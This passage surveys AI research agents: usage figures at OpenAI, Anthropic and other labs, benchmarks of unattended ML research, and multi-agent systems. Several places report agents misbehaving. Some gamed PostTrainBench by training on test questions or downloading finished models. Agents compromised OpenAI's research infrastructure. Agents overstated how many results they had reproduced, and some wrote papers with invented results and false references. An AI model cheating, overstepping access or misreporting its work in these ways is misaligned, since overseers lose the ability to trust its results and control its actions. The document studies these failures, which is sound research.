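A ratio of 3.1 means 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human workday. If every researcher kept a single agent running day and night, the ratio would be 3.0. Before June 2026, the actual ratio was below 1.

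These figures measure how long agents run, not how much they produce. An agent that makes no progress for eight hours adds one agent-workday, the same as an agent that finds a serious bug in that time. A faster model that did the same work in half the time would lower the figure. Kahn nevertheless opens his article by saying that the agents "produce more than three days of research output" for each day that people work, which running time cannot show.

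The ratio also doesn't show how much use varies between people. The 90th percentile uses roughly 12 times as much as the median. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a June study of the whole company, found that users at the 99th percentile regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours a day, or 7.5 agent-workdays. A minority of enthusiasts could account for much of the total.

Use is growing quickly. In the same study, the median use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, doubling about every five weeks. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds that the value of the tokens researchers use has recently grown at a similar pace. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November some researchers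 were using up to $23,000 worth of tokens a day.

Use grew across the company, not just in research. Median use rose 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department over the same months. Much of the growth in research may therefore come from the general move from chatbots to agents rather than from new ways of doing experiments.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens by type of work, using a classification from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running jobs, analysing results and communicating them. In January 2026, most of the work was writing code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the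 work.

Counting tokens probably understates the agents' part in planning, because an agent can recommend one of ten experiments in a paragraph, then write thousands of tokens of code to run it. But OpenAI says people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since the data began in January 2025. This could be because agents were taking over the work of launching and checking runs. However, OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly over this period, and researchers with more GPUs would run more experiments even without agents.

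Researchers at OpenAI now ask each other for less help, which is a better sign that they have come to rely on agents. Posts have declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where people now ask these questions instead. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. More reliable infrastructure could also have reduced the number of questions, but staff said agents are especially good at this kind of troubleshooting.

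Researchers presumably used to ask mostly operational questions in that channel, such as why a job had crashed. An answer in a shared channel also helps the next person with the same problem, whereas an answer in a private session with an agent may help only the person who asked. An employee quoted by Anthropic calls each question put to Claude instead of a colleague "a lost bid for human collaboration".

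### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI updated its figures on November 18 in a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
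| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of task. Their estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. Monitoring is a large part of running experiments unattended, so agents may be more useful for that work than their average success rate suggests.

The October figures show that, a month after OpenAI declared it had met its goal of a research intern, its agents still failed at or needed help with about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person most of a working day. The definition of the intern covers tasks several times longer, but it allows for human direction, so the figures are compatible with the announcement. "Intern" here describes a system that needs regular supervision. OpenAI had already noted in its September report that people intervened at least once in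 more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months.

These rates are estimates. For the September figures, an AI agent classified the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Tasks with a clear outcome are probably the ones agents handle best, which would make the rates too high. The mix of tasks also changes over time. The success rate may rise as researchers learn which tasks to keep for themselves, or fall as they hand over harder ones.

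OpenAI still has no direct measure of research progress that it can credit to agents. Two of the three outputs in the November report, lines of code changed and research experiments, measure activity. The third, ECI, appears to be an index of model capability, which also rises when the company buys more computing power.

### Figures from other laboratories

Of the figures that several companies publish, the share of new code written by AI comes closest to measuring how widely research agents are used. Anthropic's figure covers code that enters its codebase. Google's figure, reported in The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, covers code that AI generates and engineers then review. Snap has published a similar number, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*.

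| Company | Share of new code written by AI | Earlier share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 80% (May 2026) | Low single digits (before February 2025) |
| Google | 75% | 25% (October 2024) |
| Snap | At least 65% | No data |

These numbers are too similar to be much evidence about research agents. Snap's share is close to Google's, though Snap is not a frontier lab. Meta's figures differ from the others because they are targets. According to internal documents cited by TechSpot, Meta expected 65% of engineers on some teams to use AI for more than three-quarters of their code in the first half of 2026. Engineers with such a target have a reason to use AI whether or not it helps.

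Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that access to Claude Mythos Preview, then an internal model, let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

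Anthropic's success rate for the most open-ended tasks was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That is much higher than OpenAI's rates, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI sorts them by how long a person would need, and an open-ended problem can be a short one. Anthropic also uses Claude to judge whether Claude succeeded.

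Anthropic has one system that is on by default, an automated reviewer running on Claude that reads proposed changes to the company's code before they merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The reviewer is standard infrastructure for software engineering, but Anthropic gives no comparable figure for experiments, such as the share of training runs that agents start on their own.

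Google has published even less that bears on research. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, writes about a shift to "agentic workflows", and his example is a complex code migration that agents and engineers completed six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. That figure does not measure how much of Google DeepMind's experimental work agents do.

### Researchers and engineers elsewhere

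In the most detailed survey, METR (2026) questioned 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On average they had been programming for 12 years but using agents for only 7 months, so few can have had time to build a long record of experiments with them.

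The sample is not representative. METR found participants through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. People who like AI tools may have been more willing to answer, although most participants were paid.

METR asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR attributes this to people using AI for tasks that have become easy but matter less, such as building an elaborate dashboard for their data. The same could be true of experiments. If agents make runs easy to launch, researchers will launch some they would once have rejected as a waste of time, and the number of experiments will rise faster than the knowledge gained.

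Even the lower estimates may be too high. METR's staff, who know about earlier studies in which people overestimated the benefits of AI, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

The survey also collected data on the permissions people give their agents and how they review the results. These data could help distinguish supervised coding from unattended work, but METR has not yet analysed them.

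Academic scientists who use ChatGPT mostly don't use it as a research agent. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on OpenAI's plan for academic researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer. Everyone in the study had signed up for the plan, so the study can't show how many academics use AI at all, and only some of the participants work in computer science.

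These scientists often asked AI what to investigate when they were exploring a new direction. Once they had a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked AI to refine or evaluate it. AI can thus influence which questions scientists study without running any experiments. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, run many experiments that people chose.

According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. This practical obstacle in other sciences matters less in machine learning, because the experiments run on a computer, where an agent can start them, watch them and read the results.

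Surveys of software engineers rarely distinguish between people who accept a suggested line of code and people who leave an agent to rewrite a training program overnight. Jellyfish (2026), which sells software for managing engineering teams, found that 53% of respondents used AI to write code and 49% used it to review code, up from 20% a year earlier. The 53% could include both kinds of user.

Long delegated tasks are common well beyond research. OpenAI estimates in its June study that by May 2026 about a quarter of individual Codex users had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than eight hours. An AI model estimated the times, and the figure includes users who made only one such request. It is still a useful base rate for research teams that sometimes give an agent a day's work, since many ordinary users have tried the same.

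### Counting the public software

Another way to estimate adoption is to count the software. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) catalogues 139 public GitHub repositories and 101 papers on AI-assisted research as of June 10, 2026. The catalogue includes benchmarks, code libraries and lists of links as well as working agents. Of the 139 repositories, 38 neither compare candidates nor have any mechanism for accepting a result. Only 48 rely entirely on a program to decide what to accept, as Karpathy's loop does, while 33 rely on a language model and 19 combine the two.

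The number of repositories is growing quickly. On July 26 the two researchers collected 962 public repositories created since June 10, and 319 passed an automatic filter. The 962 were a sample of what their searches could find, and the filter did not establish that each one was a working research agent. The existence of a repository also doesn't show that a team uses the software. Similarly, people can download a packaged agent such as ml-intern, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, and never give it a training job. The count excludes private systems, including those at the frontier labs.

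The spread of autoresearch at Shopify shows how popularity can be misleading. One of its engineers wanted to shorten a 30-minute wait for automated tests and first asked an agent to do it in one attempt. The result did not build. He then made an extension that applied Karpathy's loop to the build time. It made one build 65% faster, after he had rejected unacceptable shortcuts such as deleting files. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive, contributed 32 sets of changes, and the published extension soon had more than 3,600 stars on GitHub.

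Shopify employees now share their successes with the autonomous loop in an internal channel called #autoresearch-wins. The engineer's examples are faster tests, builds and web-page components, and none involves training a model. The loop has clearly spread through the company, but employees use it for tedious optimisation that nobody had time for, so it would be a mistake to count them as machine-learning researchers.

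### Which teams have standard infrastructure

One of the four tests of standard infrastructure is whether a team shares one system, and usage figures don't measure that. The number of agent-workdays at OpenAI would be the same whether its thousands of agents worked from one experiment record or from thousands of separate conversations.

Hardly anyone has tested whether people miss their agents, though it would be easy to do. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate the salaries and partly because employers, not employees, receive most of the benefit. It suggests measuring the loss directly by taking the tools away from some participants for a month.

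OpenAI had a related interruption on July 20, 2026, when it shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. The computing power going into reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) fell sharply. On August 7, OpenAI further restricted work on its new Astra model. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2%, but work on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

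Researchers evidently found other uses for the GPUs. The episode does not show how much losing their agents would affect their work, because the August restrictions applied to the model under development and the figures measure GPU use, not project delays.

The table applies all four tests to how each type of team uses agents for experiments. Evidence about ordinary coding counts only where noted.

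| Type of team | On by default | Shared by most of the team | Record carries over between projects | Missed when gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | No data for experiments; Anthropic has automatic code review | Partly: at least half of OpenAI's researchers use coding agents daily, but no data on a shared experiment record | No data | Partly: OpenAI's researchers ask people for less help, but no measured slowdown |
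| Large recommendation and advertising teams | No data | Not at Tencent, where two developers' accounts issued every command; no data for most others | Yes at Meta; within a single campaign at Amazon and Kuaishou | No data |
| Other companies | No data | Partly: eight engineers at NetApp use one queue | Too early to tell at NetApp; no data elsewhere | No data |
| Academic groups | No data | No data: the surveys cover individuals | No data | No data |

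## Benchmark tests of research without supervision

Company reports reveal little about how often research agents fail. Benchmarks are a better guide to how reliable an unattended agent is, because every agent gets the same task, baseline and limits, and the designers can repeat each run and count the failures. But they reveal less than company reports about how useful an agent would be to a particular team.

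Agents' results depend heavily on how quickly they can tell whether their work is good. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) finds that agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to check, but do much worse when it is not. Benchmarks of machine-learning research show the same pattern.

### Tasks with a quick score

PostTrainBench is close to everyday work at an AI lab. It tests *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. The agent gets a small base model, a target test and ten hours on one high-end GPU, but no starter code or training data. In March, *PostTrainBench* (2026) reported an average of 23.2% for the best agent, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions of the models. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported new scores for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B.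 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex, raised its score from 4.5% to 36.5%, while the developer's version scored 44.8%.

The best agent's score rose from 45% to 81% of the developers' score in eight months, although the March average covers several base models and the November average covers only Qwen3-4B. The comparison also favours the agents, because they prepare a model for one test at a time, while the developers' versions are built for general use. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the developer's version at calling software functions (93.5% to 84%) but lost in competition mathematics (15% to 26.7%). In the March study, some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model.

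Better harnesses have also raised scores. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several that did so by adding structure to the agent's loop. One makes planning, data preparation, training and logging separate steps, and another saves evidence from earlier attempts for reuse.

Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIGym*, spare the agent most of the setting up. It calls ready-made services to train, run and test a model, and it may change the model's harness as well as its weights. They measure how much of the possible improvement the agent achieves:

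share of gap closed = (final score − initial score) ÷ (100 − initial score)

Claude Opus 5 had $500 to spend on these services for each test. It raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, from 17.67% to 50.33%, closing 40% of the gap. It closed 97% of the gap in competition mathematics and an average of 48% over five tests. The agents could use stronger models to write the training data, so part of the gain probably came from copying those models' existing abilities. Meng and colleagues have not yet tested whether the improved systems are any better at making the next improvement.

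Quick scoring also helps developers train better agents. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, trained a fairly small model on past data-science competitions. After each experiment, the model received a reward, from −1 for a crash it had caused to about 2 for a gold-medal result. Its medal rate on 22 other competitions rose from 38% to 73%, close to the 77% of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody can score the quality of research questions thousands of times in this way, which helps explain why agents have improved fastest on tasks with a score.

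High scores do not require new ideas, however. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks from the AutoLab benchmark, such as speeding up GPU code or improving a small model, with 2 to 12 hours for each task. Every model tried every task three times. Language models then judged each model's best solution to each task and found only 3 of the 252 to be novel. The rest adapted or combined known techniques.

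The models also differed more in reliability than in their best work. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strongest and weakest models were 0.237 apart on average, but only 0.122 apart when Li and colleagues counted the best of three attempts. A team can make up for an unreliable agent by running a six-hour task three times and keeping the best result, but doing the same with a month-long project would be expensive.

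### Beating a published method

*ResearchGym* tests whether an agent can raise a score with an idea of its own. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five award-winning papers from 2025 conferences and removed each paper's new method from its code. They kept the data, the scoring program and the older methods the paper had compared its own with. The agent had up to 12 hours on one GPU and $10 of language-model use to invent a method that beat the strongest older one. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, mostly the same problem on different datasets.

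An agent running on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, tried each task three times. It beat the baseline in 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The successful run was on a task about explaining a model's predictions from time series. On one of the two measures, the agent scored 0.589, above both the baseline (0.448) and the original paper's method (0.463). On the other, it scored 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573, so the win depends on averaging the two.

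Garikaparthi and colleagues then told the agent the main idea of the missing method. The agent still failed to beat the baselines, so a lack of ideas was not its only problem. In one run, it correctly planned a program to generate extra training data, but the program produced none, and the agent trained without the extra data.

The agent also gave up on jobs too early and managed parallel runs badly. When the researchers gave it a tool for running several jobs at once, its average score fell from 39% of the original papers' scores to 13%. In one case, it launched three training jobs, took their empty logs as a sign of failure and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. In another, it checked a job more than 55 times without noticing that it had stalled.

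Its ideas were also repetitive. In more than 20 runs on one task, the agent proposed only variations on the same recipe, under different names. This probably made it less successful, since *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2025) found that agents that tried a wide range of ideas did better than agents that kept refining one.

The newest models in the study date from late 2025. With twice the time and money, GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 62% of the original papers' scores and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 24%. Neither appears to have beaten the baseline on any task, though Claude came within 1% on one. ResearchGym seems to have no published scores for later models, so it cannot show how much agents have improved at this kind of work in 2026.

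### Reproducing published results

Reproducing a paper requires the operational knowledge to make someone else's experiment work, but no new idea. Agents do this well when the paper comes with working code. CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which they rerun such code, is now so easy that it no longer distinguishes the best models from one another.

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, chose 100 papers from a 2025 conference without requiring that the code work or even exist. For each paper they fixed one result to reproduce and an allowance of GPU time. Four agents tried every paper once:

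| What the paper's authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, so the agent has to train the model | 27% |
| No code, so the agent has to write it | 15% |

These rates are probably lower than the best agents could achieve, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. They also didn't have people try the same experiments. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a different number, and some of those failures may be due to chance or to problems in the original paper. For a rough human comparison, they cite a long-running effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the original code.

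The most common mistake, in 63 attempts, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Agents also judged their own success poorly. They claimed to have reproduced 128 results, but the audit confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had reproduced 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had reproduced 27. An experiment record that stored these claims unchecked would mislead agents that read it later.

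### Open-ended research

Some projects have no score to raise or published number to match, so someone has to read the result to judge it. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues built ResearchArena, a deliberately simple harness that gives an agent a computer science topic and short guidelines. The agent chooses a question, runs the experiments, writes a paper and revises it. Three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 topics, 117 in all.

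An AI reviewer that saw only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.42 for papers that people had submitted to ICLR, a leading conference. Scores fell when AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 agent-written papers was good enough for a top conference. Two of the researchers also checked every paper against its files and found three main faults: invented results, too few experiments to support the claims, and experiments that departed from the agent's own plan.

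| Share of papers with the fault | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text does not match the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or wrong references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

When Zhang and colleagues gave Codex much faster hardware to repeat the eight topics that need a GPU, its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. They conclude that the bottleneck was the design of the experiments, not compute. That holds for Codex, which planned the fewest experiments of the three agents, about six per paper, but an agent with more ambitious plans might have used the extra computing power.

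Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used stronger models and better reviewers. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for language-model use and further credit for GPUs. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

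The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled the human authors'. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, found no effect and reported the lack of effect as a finding. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses during the project, but the agents added caveats to the text instead of designing better experiments. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all the same faults.

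Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) reports that agents given the context of 152 leading conference papers often did not reach the same decisions as the human authors. Such a mismatch is weaker evidence of poor judgement than a rejection, since a different decision can be just as good.

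Progress is harder to track on open-ended work than on scored tasks, because nobody has given the same open-ended test to successive generations of models, and a newer model's work can be much better than an older one's and still be rejected. Models stronger than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol have since appeared, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them on more papers. The tests establish that, by the summer of 2026, agents could carry out the experiments in a research project much better than they could decide which experiments would settle the question.

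### Whether longer runs help

METR's RE-Bench (2024) gave agents and human experts the same seven machine-learning problems under several time limits. The agents scored higher under short limits, but the experts improved more with extra time. If that is still true, an agent that runs for months may achieve little more than one that runs for a day, unless it retains what it learns between sessions.

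The GPT-5 agent in ResearchGym fitted this pattern, making most of its progress early and levelling off after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues resumed its best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10, but the results did not improve.

For models from the middle of 2026, part of the explanation is that they stop too early. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, analysed 665 of the AutoLab runs and separated two reasons why average scores level off:

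average progress per hour = share of runs still working × progress per hour in those runs

Runs that had ended accounted for 28% of the levelling off, and slower progress in the runs that continued accounted for the rest. In two-thirds of all runs the agent decided to stop, typically after about a third of the time allowed. It usually stopped just after submitting a version of its work, whether or not that version was an improvement. The agent checked the clock in only one run in ten.

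Agents often stopped too early. When one run ended, other runs of the same model on the same task with similar scores went on to gain another 4.8 points out of 100. Zheng and colleagues calculate that automatically restarting the agent whenever it quits would add 4.4 points within the same time limit. Nokia's researchers had used their restart script for the same purpose. Restarting doesn't always work. In one long run described in *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), agents writing GPU code kept declaring their work optimal and waiting, despite restarts and instructions to continue.

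Some newer systems do benefit from extra time. *AREX-2* (2026) describes an agent whose average score on 188 programming problems rose from 65.9 after two hours to 70.7 after five, with almost half of that gain in the last hour. On the same problems, two DeepSeek models stopped improving after two to three hours. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), where agents write training data for other models, Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 with 45 minutes to 0.541 with three hours. Meng and colleagues raised the budget from $500 to $1,000 for four pairings of an agent and a test, and three did better.

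Models of late 2026 can therefore gain from longer runs, but these gains come from a few extra hours or a few hundred dollars. The six-day projects of Kirgis and colleagues come closest to testing long operation, and they went badly. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They left more than half of their language-model budget unspent, although they could see the balance and had been told to use it.

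None of these newer studies gives human experts the same extra time, so they can't show whether people still gain more from it than agents do. Such comparisons are expensive. When METR expanded its task set in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

### What benchmarks leave out

Benchmark designers need experiments small enough to repeat. Each ResearchGym task fits on one GPU, and AutoLab allows at most 12 hours, enough time for only one of Amazon's shorter book-embedding experiments. An agent that gets only a few results a week has to choose its experiments much more carefully than one that gets a score every few minutes, and hardly any benchmark tests that skill.

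The code and papers are also public, and a model may have read them in training. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose recent papers and blocked 160 web addresses to prevent this, while Salunkhe and colleagues accept that their agents may have seen some of the released code. An agent working with a company's private code has no such advantage and has to learn the local tools and conventions from documents, past experiments or its own mistakes.

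An agent in a benchmark never has to work out which of its earlier results still hold, because the baseline stays the same. In a working team, colleagues improve the model while an experiment is running, so a change that beat Monday's version may add nothing to Friday's.

The agent in these tests cannot ask anyone for help, which makes them harder than work at OpenAI, where people often step in. But the tests are also easier in one way, because their designers have already done much of the work that takes research judgement. For ResearchGym, they narrowed 1,387 papers down to five with a clear question, a sound measure and a strong baseline, whereas a research team has to find such problems for itself.

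Most of these agents also began each task with no record of earlier work, so their scores measure how well they perform without experience. A team that runs agents for months also needs to know how much they improve with experience.

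## Whether many agents do better than one

Most agents in those benchmarks worked alone. A company that wants more research done can also run many agents at once, but whether the group is worth its cost depends on what it is compared with. Ten agents will usually beat one agent with a tenth of their combined computing power. A fairer test gives both sides the same number of experiments, or compares a team whose members share findings against the best of an equal number of agents working in isolation.

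### Leaders, shared records and self-forming teams

Some groups have a leader, an agent that splits the problem into parts and assigns them to workers. In groups without a leader, the agents read and write a shared record, and each decides for itself what to try. *AgentRxiv* (2025) was an early version of such a record, a preprint server where separate groups of agents uploaded their papers and searched for one another's. Agents in self-forming teams also use the record to agree on research directions, divide into teams, and regroup when a direction stops producing useful results.

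Sharing helps because an agent can start from a teammate's success. Suppose a problem has ten stages and an agent has an even chance of passing each one. An agent working alone completes all ten about once in a thousand attempts (½¹⁰), and at least one of four isolated agents does so 0.4% of the time. If the four agents share every success, the group has a 15/16 chance of passing each stage, because only one of them needs to pass it, and completes all ten 52% of the time.

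Sharing information helps only if the agents can tell a success from a failure. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) proves that sharing can have an exponential advantage when agents can make that check. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where the agents had no such check, teams that communicated did no better than the same number of independent attempts.

A team of AI agents can do better than the same number of agents working alone, but a leader can make the team worse. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares groups of ten agents on 12 tasks. A leaderless team with a shared forum did better than the best of ten isolated agents on eight of the tasks. On one task, classifying the nodes of a network, the team averaged 79.0 and the best isolated agent averaged 69.1 in the same time. But when one agent assigned the work,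 the team did worse than isolated agents on three tasks, whatever the time limit. The agents ran on a mid-sized open model, Qwen3.8-27B, and a stronger model might lead better.

Agents without a leader can duplicate each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* describes a run in which four agents shared notes while improving a software library that reads XML files. Within 13 minutes, two of them had each built the same two features. One had announced its plan for the second feature, but the other would see the announcement only if it re-read the right note. A shared record of finished work therefore doesn't prevent duplication unless it also shows what each agent is about to do.

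### AutoScientists

Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, describe a system of self-forming teams that handles this problem with a queue. It normally has nine agents. Three analysts study past results and propose experiments, and the other six run them. All nine use a shared forum to suggest research directions, criticise each other's suggestions and vote on when to end the discussion. The analyst whose name comes last in the alphabet then writes down who will work on what.

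Each team has its own queue of experiments. An agent has to claim an experiment before running it, and the software rejects a second claim on the same one. Failures go on a list of dead ends, and an analyst who wants to revisit one has to explain what is different this time. If about ten experiments in a row bring no improvement, the agents reopen the discussion and may form new teams.

The system also checks for lucky results, because a false success would mislead every agent that built on it. A change that beats the baseline by more than twice the usual variation between runs immediately becomes the new baseline. If the lead is smaller, the agent repeats the run with a different random seed and keeps the change only if both runs beat the baseline.

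Gao and colleagues compared the system with a single agent running Karpathy's autoresearch loop. Both used the same language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and had an equal allowance of experiments or computing power. The multi-agent system used more tokens, which favours it in the comparison.

| Test | Single agent | AutoScientists |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's task, 50 experiments (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.9790 | 0.9777 |
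| Karpathy's task, longer runs | 0.9773 (83 experiments) | 0.9777 (71 experiments) |
| Karpathy's task, about 100 experiments from a tuned baseline of 0.9777 | No improvement | 0.9730 |
| Predicting how well virus proteins bind, average of three runs (higher is better) | 0.809 | 0.838 |
| 24 biomedical tasks, average percentile on public leaderboards | 66.1 | 74.4 |

On Karpathy's original task, the team was faster than the single agent but did not end with a better score. It reached about 0.978 after 34 experiments, while the single agent needed 65. The difference between them after 50 experiments is within the noise, and one of two repeats of the team's run ended at 0.9795, worse than the single agent.

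The team did much better from the tuned baseline, where it accepted seven improvements and the single agent accepted none. One of the seven only remeasured the starting model, and each side had one run. Still, the single agent never tried the first real improvement, a change to the order of two steps in the model, in 100 attempts. The protein result is the most convincing because Gao and colleagues ran both sides three times. All three team runs found a useful way to rescale the values to be predicted, and none of the single-agent runs did.

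Dividing the work without sharing results was worse than using one agent. Six isolated agents, with 50 experiments between them, reached only 0.9833. Five of the six got their first improvement within two experiments by halving the batch size, as Karpathy's agent had done. Duplicate experiments like these used about a third of the budget.

Larger teams didn't help either. On Karpathy's task, where lower scores are better, teams of two, four and nine agents all reached about 0.978, but a team of 14 did worse, at 0.9821. On a version of the protein task without a starting model, 14 agents also did worse than two, scoring 0.506 compared with 0.874. Extra GPUs did save time, but less than proportionally. Four GPUs cut the average time per experiment from 9.7 minutes to 4.4, a 2.2-fold gain, because the agents still took just as long to think and read files.

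### Athanor

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a shared record without a leader on a much longer project. Each agent repeatedly reads the record, decides what to do next and requests a job, then carries on without waiting for it. Meanwhile, the system's software runs the jobs, scores the resulting models and adds every result to the record. Each score stays linked to the code, data and earlier models behind it, so an agent can start from a teammate's model and know how the teammate made it.

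Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight GPUs, spent 104 hours turning the raw model Qwen3-4B into a general assistant. They raised its average score on six tests from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of the developer's own assistant version. They also matched that version, 48.2 to 47.9, on six further tests that they did not know about. PostTrainBench let agents build a separate model for each test, but here a single model had to take them all. The developer's reasoning version is still well ahead, at 80.5. The campaign cost about $11,800, of which $1,074 went to running the agents.

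Giving agents a shared record was evidently not enough to make them use it. For almost 16 hours at the start, the agents looked at each other's files but left each other no notes and copied no models. Then the person running the campaign told them that its result would be the team's best model, a rule their instructions had left out. An agent copied a teammate's model 56 seconds later.

After that, good ideas spread within hours. One agent noticed that its model often got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most likely next token, as most of the tests required. Training didn't correct this because the model's practice answers were more varied and rarely had the fault. The agent then had the model write a quarter of its practice answers by always choosing the most likely token. With this change and a new set of practice problems, the model's score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. All four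 agents were using the method within six hours of its first use.

The agents also averaged the weights of each other's models. The best model trained by a single agent scored 61.7, and averaging models from several agents raised this to 65.5. But the 61.7 model already used a teammate's idea, and a single agent with all 32 GPUs could also have trained several models and averaged them. Zhou and colleagues did not run a campaign without sharing, so the size of the team's advantage is unknown.

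The team's main weakness was a lack of variety. Within the first hour, all four agents had independently chosen the same public collection of reasoning examples, which made up 76–87% of the public data in their first training sets. None ever ran a controlled comparison with another source. On the second day, one agent noticed that every model depended on this collection and trained one on different data. That model scored about 55 when the team's best scored about 62, and the agent dropped the approach after one round of experiments. The team's best score reached 60 within the first day and rose by only about seven points over the next three days.

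### A society of 936 agents

Athanor's agents had one goal and a score for every model. *A Society of AI Scientists* (2026), a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv, let agents choose their own questions within broad topics. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) summarises twelve weeks in which 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories shared a preprint server.

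The study began with one laboratory, grew to five and then to all 35. People provided the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents produced 936 studies, exchanged around 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they created, and linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. Most experiments trained or examined open language models with at most 14 billion parameters.

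The agents corrected their own mistakes unusually often. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents openly corrected their earlier claims before publishing them, making 32 corrections in total. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit, which suggests that the community's rules had some influence on this honesty.

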